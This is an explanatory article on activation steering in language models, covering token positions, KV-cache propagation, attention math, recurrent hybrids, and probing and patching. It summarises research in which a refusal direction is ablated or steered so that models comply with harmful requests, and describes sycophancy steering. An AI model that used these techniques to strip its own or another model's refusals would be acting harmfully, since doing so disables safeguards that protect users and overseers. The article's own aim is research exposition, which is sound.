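# Which Token Positions Must Activation Steering Target?

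## What does it mean to steer a language model at a token position?

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by editing the vectors it computes while it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Partway through the computation, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which can make the text friendlier, more truthful, or about another subject. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They computed a "wedding" vector and added it while the model continued an ordinary sentence. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained words about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector.

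A language model does not have one internal state, though. It computes a separate vector for every piece of text at every layer, so anyone who steers has to settle where the addition goes as well as how large it is. Turner and colleagues searched over layers and strengths but kept the position in the text fixed. Position matters for at least two reasons. An edit at every token disturbs far more of the computation than an edit at one. And for a narrow aim, such as keeping someone's email address out of a reply, the choice of tokens may decide whether the edit works at all. (An email address is a standard example of personally identifiable information, or PII: data that identifies a person.)

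### Tokens, layers and the cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Suppose a user types "Name the capital of France" and a chat model replies "It is Paris", with one token to a word. The model does not receive the user's words bare. A chat template adds tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and their number differs from model to model, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out. Here a single marker that opens the reply will do, which makes six prompt tokens and three reply tokens. With three layers (large models have dozens) the computation fills this grid:

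| Token | Name | the | capital | of | France | reply marker | It | is | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Stage | prefill | prefill | prefill | prefill | prefill | prefill | decoding | decoding | decoding |
| Layer 1 | h₁⁽¹⁾ | h₂⁽¹⁾ | h₃⁽¹⁾ | h₄⁽¹⁾ | h₅⁽¹⁾ | h₆⁽¹⁾ | h₇⁽¹⁾ | h₈⁽¹⁾ | h₉⁽¹⁾ |
| Layer 2 | h₁⁽²⁾ | h₂⁽²⁾ | h₃⁽²⁾ | h₄⁽²⁾ | h₅⁽²⁾ | h₆⁽²⁾ | h₇⁽²⁾ | h₈⁽²⁾ | h₉⁽²⁾ |
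| Layer 3 | h₁⁽³⁾ | h₂⁽³⁾ | h₃⁽³⁾ | h₄⁽³⁾ | h₅⁽³⁾ | h₆⁽³⁾ | h₇⁽³⁾ | h₈⁽³⁾ | h₉⁽³⁾ |
| Next token written | – | – | – | – | – | It | is | Paris | (end) |

Each h is an activation, the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL it is a list of 1,600 numbers. Reading down a column gives the residual stream of that token: a running vector which every layer reads from and adds to. It starts as an embedding, a vector the model looks up for the token, and each layer then makes two additions to it:

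uᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

The MLP is a small neural network that processes each column separately. Only attention moves information between columns. It multiplies each activation by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For column i, attention gives each readable column j a weight proportional to exp(query · key / √d), where the query is from column i, the key is from column j, and d is the number of entries in each key. It then takes the weighted average of the values.

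The list h₁, …, hᵢ in the first equation stops at i because attention is "causal", meaning that each column uses only information from itself and the columns to its left. "France" can therefore influence the reply marker and all three words of the reply, but a change at the reply marker cannot affect the activations at "France".

The model first computes the prompt's six columns in one pass, called the prefill. It turns the final vector in column 6 into a probability for each possible next token and picks "It". During decoding, the model appends "It" as token 7, computes that one column, picks "is", and continues one column at a time. It does not recompute the prompt at each step because it has stored the keys and values of all earlier tokens, at every layer, in the KV cache. Each new column reads these stored entries through attention.

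An edit to a prompt token is made once, during the prefill, and stays in the cache throughout the reply. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its prompt edits as working mainly through that cache. An edit to the reply must be repeated at every step, because each reply token occupies a new position.

Readers can also misread the grid by one column, because the model produces each word of the reply in the column to the left of that word's own. It produces "Paris" in the column of "is", and "It" in the last column of the prompt.

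### Steering as an edit to part of the grid

In its simplest form, steering takes one layer, a vector v and a number α, and performs

hᵢ ← hᵢ + αv for every position i in S.

The vector v is the steering vector, a fixed direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. The set S contains the intervention positions, the tokens whose activations the formula changes directly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use such a set explicitly in their analysis, where S is a block of the last few prompt tokens and, optionally, the first few reply tokens. Many other papers describe S only in a phrase in the methods section. With layer 2 and S = {5}, the formula directly changes only the cell h₅⁽²⁾, and any other change in the grid results from that one.

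Four choices of S cover most of the literature:

| Choice of S | Name | the | capital | of | France | reply marker | It | is | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| Last prompt token | | | | | | ● | | | |
| Reply tokens only | | | | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Everything | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The top two rows are prompt-only steering, which edits some or all of the prompt and none of the reply. The bottom row is full-sequence steering. Steering only the reply and steering the full sequence are both common. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) defines steering at the t-th generated token and notes that researchers often apply it to all generated tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides an option to steer either the whole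 sequence or only the reply.

The last prompt token in a chat model is usually part of the template, as it is here, so "steering the last prompt token" rarely means steering the user's last word. Steering only the reply tokens, read literally, does not affect the first word of the reply, because the model chooses "It" in column 6. This matters for a behaviour such as refusal, where opening with "Sure" or "Sorry" may determine the rest of the answer. Some implementations may therefore count the last prompt token as part of the reply, so two papers that both report "reply-only" steering may not have used the same S.

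The same steering strength, α, will not necessarily suit all four rows. Zhu and Zhu identify conditions under which stronger steering at one position has approximately the same effect on what attention passes to later tokens as weaker steering at several. Comparing positions at a constant α can therefore mislead, because a strength that has a mild effect at one token may ruin the text when applied at every token.

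The set S can also include tokens that an edit doesn't change. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how far each token's activation already points in the wanted direction and corrects only the activations that fall short of a threshold. S may nominally include every token, but which tokens change depends on the text.

### Where a vector comes from is a separate matter

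The most common way to compute the steering vector v is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, records activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. Each example is a sequence of tokens, so besides choosing where to add v, the researcher must choose which tokens' activations to compute it from. The positions of these tokens are called the source positions.

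Source positions and intervention positions belong to different runs of the model, often on different text, so they need not match. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) takes its vector from the last token of each example, on the reasoning that attention has by then gathered information from everything before it. It then applies that vector at every token position. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) instead starts from an average over all the tokens of each completion. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) has separate stages for generating, selecting and applying a direction, and by default it reads the direction at the last token.

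A phrase like "we steer at the last token" is thus ambiguous, because it can mean that the vector was read from that token or that it was added there. Reading a good vector from the last token shows that the distinction is easy to pick up there, but not that the vector must be added there.

Some steering vectors have no source positions in this sense. Bao and colleagues train theirs by gradient descent, adjusting v and α until the steered model gives the desired responses. Others come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to split an activation into many features, few of them active at once, and to rebuild the activation from them. Each feature has a direction that can serve as v. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) adds such directions with the same formula it uses for differences in means. Because an SAE works on one activation at a time, it can also show at which tokens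 a feature is active.

### What the founding methods chose

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, starts from a pair of short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads them to equal length, subtracts the activations of one from those of the other token by token, and adds the differences to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. The method therefore changes the first few tokens of the prompt and gives each its own vector, whereas the formula uses a single v. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose activations are single numbers. In the prompt "I love dogs", a wedding vector adds 36 to the activation of 20 at "I" in layer 6, and the model continues with 56. The activations at "love" and "dogs" stay at 35 and 5.

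They also tried other positions. Starting the addition later in the prompt steered the model more strongly, but editing the last position reliably broke the syntax of the continuation. They guess that an addition at the last position leaves the model no chance to integrate it through the usual attention processing. These remarks appear in an appendix about an early model, without a table of results, but they are among the first evidence that position matters.

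In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a model's answers more truthful. They joined questions to true and false answers and recorded activations at the last token of each pair from each attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. They trained a simple classifier on each head to tell true answers from false, then shifted only the heads whose classifiers did best (48 in their main setting for LLaMA-7B), leaving most heads unchanged. Descriptions of which tokens the method shifts differ. Li and colleagues say that the shift is repeated for each next-token prediction, and their diagram shows it at the last token. Turner and colleagues describe the method as adding its vector at all sequence positions, while according to IBM's software documentation page *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, it acts at every generated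 token. Li and colleagues also give a formula for writing the shift permanently into the model's bias terms, constants that a layer adds to whatever passes through it. A bias acts on prompt tokens too, so that version is full-sequence steering, whether or not the original code was.

Contrastive activation addition is the plainest case of source and intervention positions being different. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". One letter stands for the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user, and the other for its opposite. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter over many pairs to get a steering vector, then added it at every position after the user's prompt and at no others. The vector also shifted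 the behaviour in open-ended replies, which have no answer letter.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took their source positions from the chat template. For each template token after the user's instruction, and for each layer, they computed a candidate vector by subtracting the mean activation over harmless instructions from the mean over harmful ones. They kept the candidate that worked best on a validation set. To make a model refuse harmless requests, they added this vector at a single layer and all token positions. To stop it from refusing harmful requests, they removed the component of every activation along that direction, at all layers and token positions, so that the model could not represent it.

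In all four methods, the intervention positions are independent of what the tokens contain. Turner and colleagues started at the front of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues started after its end, and Arditi and colleagues used the whole sequence. A person who wants to change what a model writes about France might find it more natural to steer at the token "France".

### Three claims inside the locality assumption

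The natural idea is an instance of the locality assumption, which is that one can control a behaviour, or whether a particular string appears, by editing only a few identifiable token positions. This assumption contains three claims.

1. The information sits at identifiable tokens. Somewhere in the grid there is a small set of columns, which one can name in advance, that carries what the output depends on.
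2. Editing those tokens is sufficient. With S set to those columns alone, the output changes in the intended way.
3. Editing other tokens is unnecessary. Once those columns have changed, further positions in S add nothing, and leaving them out lets nothing through.

Activation patching is a standard test of where information is located in a model. It copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. For example, one could run the prompt with "Italy" in place of "France", copy h₅⁽²⁾ from that run into the France run, and check whether the reply changes to Rome. If it does, that cell carries information about the country, and the model uses that information to produce its reply. Repeating the test for each cell shows which parts of the grid carry such information.

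Such a map does not show whether steering will work at the same places. By layer 3, attention may already have copied the country from column 5 to the reply marker. Editing the activation at "France" in that layer would then come too late, even though that activation still identifies the country. Steering is also cruder than patching, because it adds the same αv to whatever activation is there, while patching inserts an activation that the model computed for some other text.

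Successful steering at a token also does not prove that the behaviour is localised there. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) argues that an effective edit at one place may be necessary for believing that a behaviour is localised there, but is not sufficient, because edits elsewhere might work equally well. Bao and colleagues, and Zhu and Zhu, find that steering a few prompt tokens, or only one, can be enough for some behaviours, but this is not evidence about where those behaviours are stored.

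If steering certain tokens is sufficient for an outcome, steering the others is unnecessary for that outcome, but it may still be needed for a different one. An edit at "France" might be enough to make the model open with "It is Rome" but not enough to keep "Paris" out of a three-paragraph reply. Other edits matter most when the aim is to suppress something. One working route through the grid is enough to produce a word, but preventing it requires blocking every route, including any that runs through a second mention of France or through words the model has just written. A test therefore needs at least two comparisons besides steering the chosen tokens. Steering every token shows whether the chosen tokens miss any of the effect, and steering every token except the chosen ones shows whether the chosen ones were needed.

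## How does a change at one token affect the words written later?

In an ordinary transformer, an edit to one activation can reach a later word by two routes, and blocking its effect requires blocking both. The edit can act through the keys and values that the model stores for the edited token, or through the words that the model writes because of the edit. Both routes can be traced in the small grid for "Name the capital of France" and its reply "It is Paris".

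### One edit, step by step

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to h₅⁽²⁾, the activation that layer 2 produces at "France". Layer 3 takes that activation as input, and the edit spreads as follows.

1. Layer 3 computes a key and a value for "France" from the edited activation, so the KV cache holds a different key and value for that token at layer 3.
2. Layer 3 adds its attention and MLP outputs to the edited activation, which changes h₅⁽³⁾ too. In a model with more layers, every deeper layer would repeat both steps.
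3. At the reply marker, attention in layer 3 reads the changed key and value. This changes h₆⁽³⁾, and with it the probabilities for the first word of the reply.
4. During decoding, columns 7, 8 and 9 each read the same changed entry from the cache.
5. If the new probabilities lead the model to open with "Rome" instead of "It", column 7 starts from a different embedding. Its activations then change at all three layers, and later columns read the results.

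Steps 3 and 4 are the cache route, and step 5 is the text route. Through the cache, an edit to the output of layer 2 cannot change anything at layers 1 and 2 of a later column, whereas a different word changes that column from the embedding upward. A small edit makes a small difference to every later column through the cache. But if the model always picks the most probable token, the edit has no effect through the text route unless it is large enough to change which token that is.

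Moving information from one token position to another through attention takes one layer. In a model with 32 layers, an edit to the output of layer 30 can move to a second position in layer 31 and from there to a third in layer 32. After that, it can affect later positions only through the text the model writes. An edit to the output of layer 10 has 22 layers left in which it can be processed and moved again. Each move can span any distance, so a late edit may still reach the end of a long reply, but the model has fewer layers left in which to use it.

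### Two rules about where an edit can act

The model produces the token at position t while processing position t−1, so only an edit at position t−1 or earlier can change that token. For example, when "Paris" follows "is", an edit must be at "is" or earlier to prevent "Paris", and an edit at "Paris" can affect only the tokens after it.

The other rule is that an edit after the last layer can directly affect only the next token. No layer remains to turn the edited activation into keys and values, so the cache doesn't change, and later words can differ only if the next token does. For most prompt tokens, such an edit has no effect. The model computes a prediction at "France", for example, but that prediction isn't used because the prompt already contains the next token.

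| Edited activation | First token that can change | Route to the words after that |
|---|---|---|
| h₅⁽²⁾ ("France", layer 2) | It | cache and text |
| h₅⁽³⁾ ("France", last layer) | none | none |
| h₆⁽³⁾ (reply marker, last layer) | It | text only |
| h₇⁽²⁾ ("It", layer 2) | is | cache and text |

### Separating the cache from the text

In ordinary generation the two routes work together, so it is hard to tell which one kept a behaviour going. Zhu and Zhu find that a short edit at the end of the prompt often influences a whole reply, but they leave open whether the edit persists in the model's internal state or is carried by the words already written. An edit after the last layer would isolate the text route, while isolating the cache requires holding the text constant.

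In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct towards a concept, such as "death" or "programming", only while it built the cache for a prewritten exchange between user and assistant. They then removed the vector and added a second user message asking whether someone had injected a concept. The visible conversation was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, steering raised the probability of "yes" from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

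Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The cached edit shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it shifted answers to questions that often confuse the model by up to 25.8 points, so it did disturb some unrelated answers. The cache also carried some information about which concept the vector represented. Predictions read from a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". The experiment shows that an edit can affect later words through the cache alone, but not that editing one token would be enough, because the vector acted on the whole first exchange and on a third of the model's layers.

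*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests a narrower edit. It fine-tunes 7-billion-parameter models to write down, step by step, the state of a system with known update rules, then changes the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next operation to the edited state instead of the written one. This shows that later words can follow the activations when they conflict with the text, at least in models trained for the task.

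Cached edits also accumulate. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer, and every later token can attend to all the earlier edits. The steering removed 99–100% of the detected expressions of doubt at every point up to the fiftieth paragraph, even though the accumulated edits could have weakened the effect or damaged long answers. Because the method keeps adding new edits, this result is weak evidence of how long a single edit lasts.

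### What attention passes on from an edited token

The cache route runs through attention, so its strength depends on how an attention head uses keys and values. For a column with query q, a head computes

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where token j has key kⱼ and value vⱼ. Dividing its unnormalised weight aⱼ by the sum of all the weights gives its share of attention.

Because vⱼ now stands for a value, let r be the steering vector. Adding r to the activation at token i changes two things:

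kᵢ becomes kᵢ + W_K r, which multiplies aᵢ by eᶜ, where c = q · W_K r / √d

vᵢ becomes vᵢ + W_V r

Here W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. Changing the key alters how much attention the token receives, and changing the value alters what it contributes. Suppose a token has 10% of a head's attention. If c = 0, its share stays at 10% and the head's output moves by 0.10 × W_V r. If c = 1, its share rises to about 23%, so the token contributes more of its original content as well as more of the steering vector.

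These formulas leave out two steps. Most models normalise an activation before computing keys and values from it, and many rotate each key by an angle that depends on its token's position.

### When a steered token can replace a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu use this formula to compare steering with prompting. Their single-token matching theorem considers a prompt whose last token is n, to which one extra token p is appended. It gives a condition under which adding some vector r to the activation at n produces exactly the same head output as appending p.

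Suppose token n has weight 3 and token p has weight 1. In the prompted run, the two together contribute a weight of 4 and an average value of (3vₙ + vₚ)/4. For token n to contribute as much alone, its value must move a quarter of the way towards vₚ, and its weight must grow from 3 to 4. Adding a quarter of the difference between the two activations, hₚ − hₙ, produces the right value but usually not the right weight. To correct the weight, we can add a multiple of another vector z, chosen so that W_V z = 0. Adding z changes the key but not the value, so we can increase the weight to 4, which corresponds to c = ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

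The theorem requires a direction z that has no effect on the head's value but does affect the score, which means q · W_K z ≠ 0. This is a mild condition for a single head. A head in GPT-2-XL turns 1,600 numbers into a value of 64 numbers, so many directions have no effect on the value.

The theorem's other assumptions are much stronger. The theorem covers one head in one layer, holds the query and all the original keys and values fixed, and omits normalisation and positional encoding. In a full run, an edit at one layer changes the queries and the context at the next, so they no longer match the states the theorem holds fixed. A layer also has many heads, and a single r that satisfies all of them may not exist.

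The vector r also depends on the query it was constructed for. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match still holds if the query changes in a way that leaves two particular attention scores unchanged. For queries outside this set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. They tested this on 100 examples using the real attention computation of OLMo 3 7B, including normalisation and positional encoding. The error was very small for queries within the set and increased with distance from it. It also tended to increase with the number of prompt tokens to imitate and the number of tokens steered.

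An ordinary difference-in-means vector for safe behaviour pointed partly in the same direction as the constructed vector r at every layer examined. This overlap makes the theorem relevant to practical steering, but it does not mean that a practical steering vector reproduces a prompt.

### Trading positions for strength

The same approach gives a rule for concentrating an edit on fewer tokens. Suppose a researcher adds λr at several positions and wants to get the same head output by adding βr at only one of them. The strength to use is

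β* = λ × (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

Suppose four steered tokens have attention shares of 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and unsteered tokens have the other 0.80. If the shares do not change, steering all four at strength λ moves the head's output by λ × 0.20 × W_V r. Steering only the first at strength β moves it by β × 0.10 × W_V r. These are equal when β = 2λ, so steering only the first token needs twice the strength for the same effect. Steering only the last, whose share is 0.02, would need ten times the strength.

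The rule is exact only if c = 0, meaning the steering vector does not change how much attention the tokens get. Suppose λ = 1 and c = 0.5. Steering all four tokens then raises their combined share from 20% to 29%, while steering the first at double strength raises its share from 10% to 23%. The added values no longer match, at 0.29 × W_V r and 0.46 × W_V r. Zhu and Zhu prove an upper bound on this error that shrinks towards zero as c does. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, they compared steering 128 positions at λ = 0.1 with steering a single token at a range of strengths. The strength the rule predicts gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

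That match holds at one step but may not last for a whole reply. Each new token has its own query and so its own attention shares. If the shares in the example became 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10 at the next word, steering the first token alone would require ten times the original strength, and a setting of 2λ would be five times too weak. The shares also differ between heads at the same word, so the required strength does too. Full-sequence steering also adds a steered position with every token written, which keeps increasing the total in the numerator, while the single edit stays the same.

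The rule also assumes that the reading column has the same activation in both cases. But full-sequence steering also adds the vector directly to that column's residual stream, and from there it reaches the MLP without going through attention. Once the outputs of the two runs differ, they no longer share a context. Zhu and Zhu therefore choose their strengths by testing behaviour rather than relying on β*. They also point out that faithfully imitating full steering might reproduce its damage to the model's abilities.

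### Does steering change attention scores or values?

How well the strength rule works depends on whether steering vectors act mainly through values or through keys and queries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) investigated this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered each model at one layer and at every token of the prompt and reply. Steering in one direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering in the other made them comply with harmful ones.

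To find out how much the attention scores matter, they ran the model twice for each new token, first without steering and then with it. In the steered run, they replaced the attention weights at every layer with those from the unsteered run, so the vector could alter what each token contributed but not how much attention it received. They let the model pick a token in this steered run, then repeated the procedure for the next one. They used a similar procedure to freeze the values. In two further tests they subtracted only the vector's direct contribution, either to the values or to the inputs of the MLPs.

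| What the test removed | Average loss of steering performance | Harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B complied with (80% under normal steering) |
|---|---|---|
| All effects on attention weights | 8.83% | 74% |
| All effects on values | 64.00% | 6% |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.00% | 20% |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17% | 57% |

The averages cover three models and both directions of steering. They do not add up to 100% because the effects overlap. A change that enters through a value in one layer also reaches the MLPs of that layer and the next. Refusal steering thus works mainly through what attention carries from one token to another, and much less through which tokens receive attention. The largest loss from freezing the attention weights was 15%, for Llama 3.2 3B on harmful requests.

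Cheng and colleagues also traced which connections between components carried the effect. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of it, and almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys. They then passed the steering vector through the value and output matrices of individual heads and looked up which words the results favoured. In Gemma, the favoured words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never", even for a steering vector that did not itself correspond to sensible words.

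This finding may partly result from steering every token. When all the keys that a head reads shift by the same W_K r, every attention score changes by the same amount, so the shares of attention stay the same. The cancellation is incomplete, because the query also changes and because of normalisation and positional encoding, but it removes much of the effect a steering vector could have through keys. Steering a single token changes only that token's score, so this cancellation does not occur. Attention scores could therefore matter more in single-token steering than the 8.83% figure suggests. The experiments also cover only refusal, at a single layer in each model.

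### Editing the cache directly

If an edit to the prompt reaches the reply through stored keys and values, one can skip the activation and change the stored entries. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt normally and then, at every layer, alter the entry for one token:

new key = old key + cᵏ × (key steering vector)

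new value = old value + cᵛ × (value steering vector)

cᵏ and cᵛ are separate steering strengths for the keys and values. Like most steering vectors, the vectors here are differences in means, but Belitsky and colleagues compute them from keys and values. They compared prompts containing examples with step-by-step reasoning to prompts containing the same examples with only the answers. They wanted to make small models reason at greater length.

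An activation edit affects the deeper layers of its own column as well as later columns, but a cache edit affects only later columns. The model has already finished computing the edited column, so a new value at layer 5 doesn't change the stored value at layer 6. The method therefore needs a separate vector for every layer, and its edits cannot build on one another within the column as activation edits can.

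Belitsky and colleagues wanted to edit the cache entry of the last prompt token. As the rule about positions predicts, this edit would come too late to affect the first word of the reply, because by the time the entry exists, the model has already computed the activation from which it picks that word. They therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model uses the edited entry when it processes the added token, and picks the first word from the resulting activation.

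A single edit of this kind nearly doubled the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers across four reasoning benchmarks, from 156 tokens to 297. Accuracy changed less consistently. It rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on science questions but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on arithmetic word problems. The method added almost no running time, taking about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for activation steering. Belitsky and colleagues report that it was also more accurate than activation steering in almost all cases. But their activation steering acted on every token of the reply, so the two methods differed in both the positions edited and the kind of edit, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

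Keys seem to tolerate less change than values. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, the best strengths were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that, in a similar attempt, changing both cached keys and values at a strength of 1.0 cut the output's coherence to 27%. Its method now changes only values, which, unlike keys, are not rotated by position. Edits to the middle third of the layers produced the full effect in a Qwen model and 92% of it in a Llama model.

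### Models with recurrent layers

A growing number of language models use attention in only some of their layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released hybrids, which combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones. According to *Tandem* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet.

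A recurrent layer does not keep a separate entry for each token. It keeps a state of fixed size, here a matrix M, and updates it at every token. Leaving out some detail, *STEPQuant* (2026) gives the update for Gated DeltaNet as

new M = gM + w × k(v − v̂)ᵀ

where k and v are the current token's key and value, and v̂ is the value that the state gM already returns for that key. The number g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives. The write gate w, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer records the new token. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by a query.

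An edit at one token changes that token's k and v, and therefore what the recurrent layer writes into M. Each later token multiplies that contribution by g, and may overwrite part of it if its own key is similar. Without any overwriting, about 37% of the contribution would remain after 100 tokens if g were fixed at 0.99, and about 90% if g were fixed at 0.999. In practice, the model computes g at each token, so the rate of decay depends on the text. The model's attention layers also store the edited token's key and value, which later tokens don't alter. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes a third, short-lived way for an edit to affect later tokens in the Qwen3.5 models. Each recurrent layer keeps a small window of recent inputs, which it mixes into the keys and values of the next few tokens. Both rules about where an edit can act still hold, because recurrent layers also work from left to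 right and pass their results to the next layer.

Ordinary activation steering therefore affects the recurrent state without being adapted to do so. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), an early test of this, found that contrastive activation addition worked on Mamba, a purely recurrent model, though many behaviours changed somewhat less than in a comparable transformer.

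Researchers have since begun to edit the recurrent mechanism directly. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) presents a method meant to make models less sycophantic and less stubborn. The method lowers the write gate at some chosen tokens and raises it at others while a hybrid model processes the prompt. It does not change the gates during the reply, but the reply starts from the altered state.

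In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) inserted concepts into models and then asked the models to name them, supplying the start of the answer. In Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid model, the inserted word was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials when the concept was put into the recurrent state, and in none of 99 when it was put into the residual stream. Insertion into the state worked less often on the other recurrent models tested, succeeding in 49 of 101 trials on Mamba-3, 4 of 99 on Mamba-2 and none of 99 on Mamba-1. A different kind of edit to Mamba-2's state did much better, bringing a chosen word into the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, so the outcome depends on the edit as well as the model.

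Cache steering at a chosen token has no direct counterpart in a recurrent layer. Once the layer has processed the next token, its state M mixes the contributions of both, so no entry belongs to the earlier token alone. Changing what the layer recorded at "France" would require restoring a copy of the state saved just before that token and processing the text again from there.

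## Which token positions hold a given piece of information?

The first part of the locality assumption is that a few identifiable tokens carry the information the output depends on. These are often not the tokens a reader would pick. To find them, researchers train a classifier on the activations at each position, patch activations one position at a time, or look for tokens that attend strongly to a known instruction.

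### Training a probe at each position

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from a single activation. To find out where a model represents sentiment, one could collect film reviews labelled positive or negative, record the activation at the last full stop of each, and train a probe on half of the reviews. If the probe classifies the other half correctly, the activation at the full stop carries information about sentiment. Repeating the test at other positions and layers shows where a simple classifier can read the property.

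A probe may succeed for the wrong reason, though. If every harmful request in a dataset contains a violent word and no harmless one does, a probe that detects violent words will look like a probe for harm. An activation may also contain information that the model never uses to write its reply.

Even the sign of a steering vector's effect is uncertain. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet adding them to the model's activations weakened the concept in its output. Steering with such a vector moved later attention heads towards the state they have when the concept is absent. The team used this shift to identify the inverted vectors without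 generating any text. Inference-Time Intervention picks its heads by probe accuracy, and reversing the sign of the inverted vectors improved it in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

### Patching one position at a time

Activation patching tests more directly whether an activation affects the output. According to *PatchLens* (2026), if copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's shifts the answer, for example from "Paris" towards "Rome", then that activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

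The interpretation of an activation patching result depends on the direction of the patch. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If two tokens hold the same fact and the model needs only one of them, restoring either token repairs the answer, but corrupting either one alone changes nothing. Each token is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who ran only the corruption test would wrongly conclude that the fact was somewhere else.

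The choice of metric can also distort which positions appear to hold the information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a metric based on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide effects elsewhere, so a few positions stand out too sharply.

Patching only one direction within an activation, rather than the whole activation, adds the risk that the output changes by a route the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two prompts but has no effect on anything later, while the other can affect the output but does not normally differ between the prompts. A patch along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to activate the second, which changes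 the output. A steering vector is also a single direction, so it may work in the same way.

### Following attention to an instruction

Probing and patching every position takes many runs. A cheaper guide is available when the researcher has put the concept into the prompt as an instruction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, add a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" to half of their prompts. At each layer they then give every candidate token t a score:

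score(t) = the maximum over prompts of Σⱼ A(t, j)

Here A(t, j) is the share of attention that token t gives to token j of the prefix. The token with the highest score supplies the activations for that layer's steering vector. If one template token gives 30% of its attention to the prefix and the next gives 12%, the method reads activations from the first.

A high attention score shows that the token attended to the prefix at that layer. It does not show what information the token received, which also depends on the values, or whether later layers use that information. A low score is even weaker evidence, because a token can receive the prefix's content indirectly, from another token that attended to the prefix in an earlier layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues treat attention as a heuristic and judge it by whether the resulting vectors steer well.

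### Facts gather at the end of a name

The best-known map of positions comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of patching called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Each test took three runs:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
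2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model would probably get the answer wrong.
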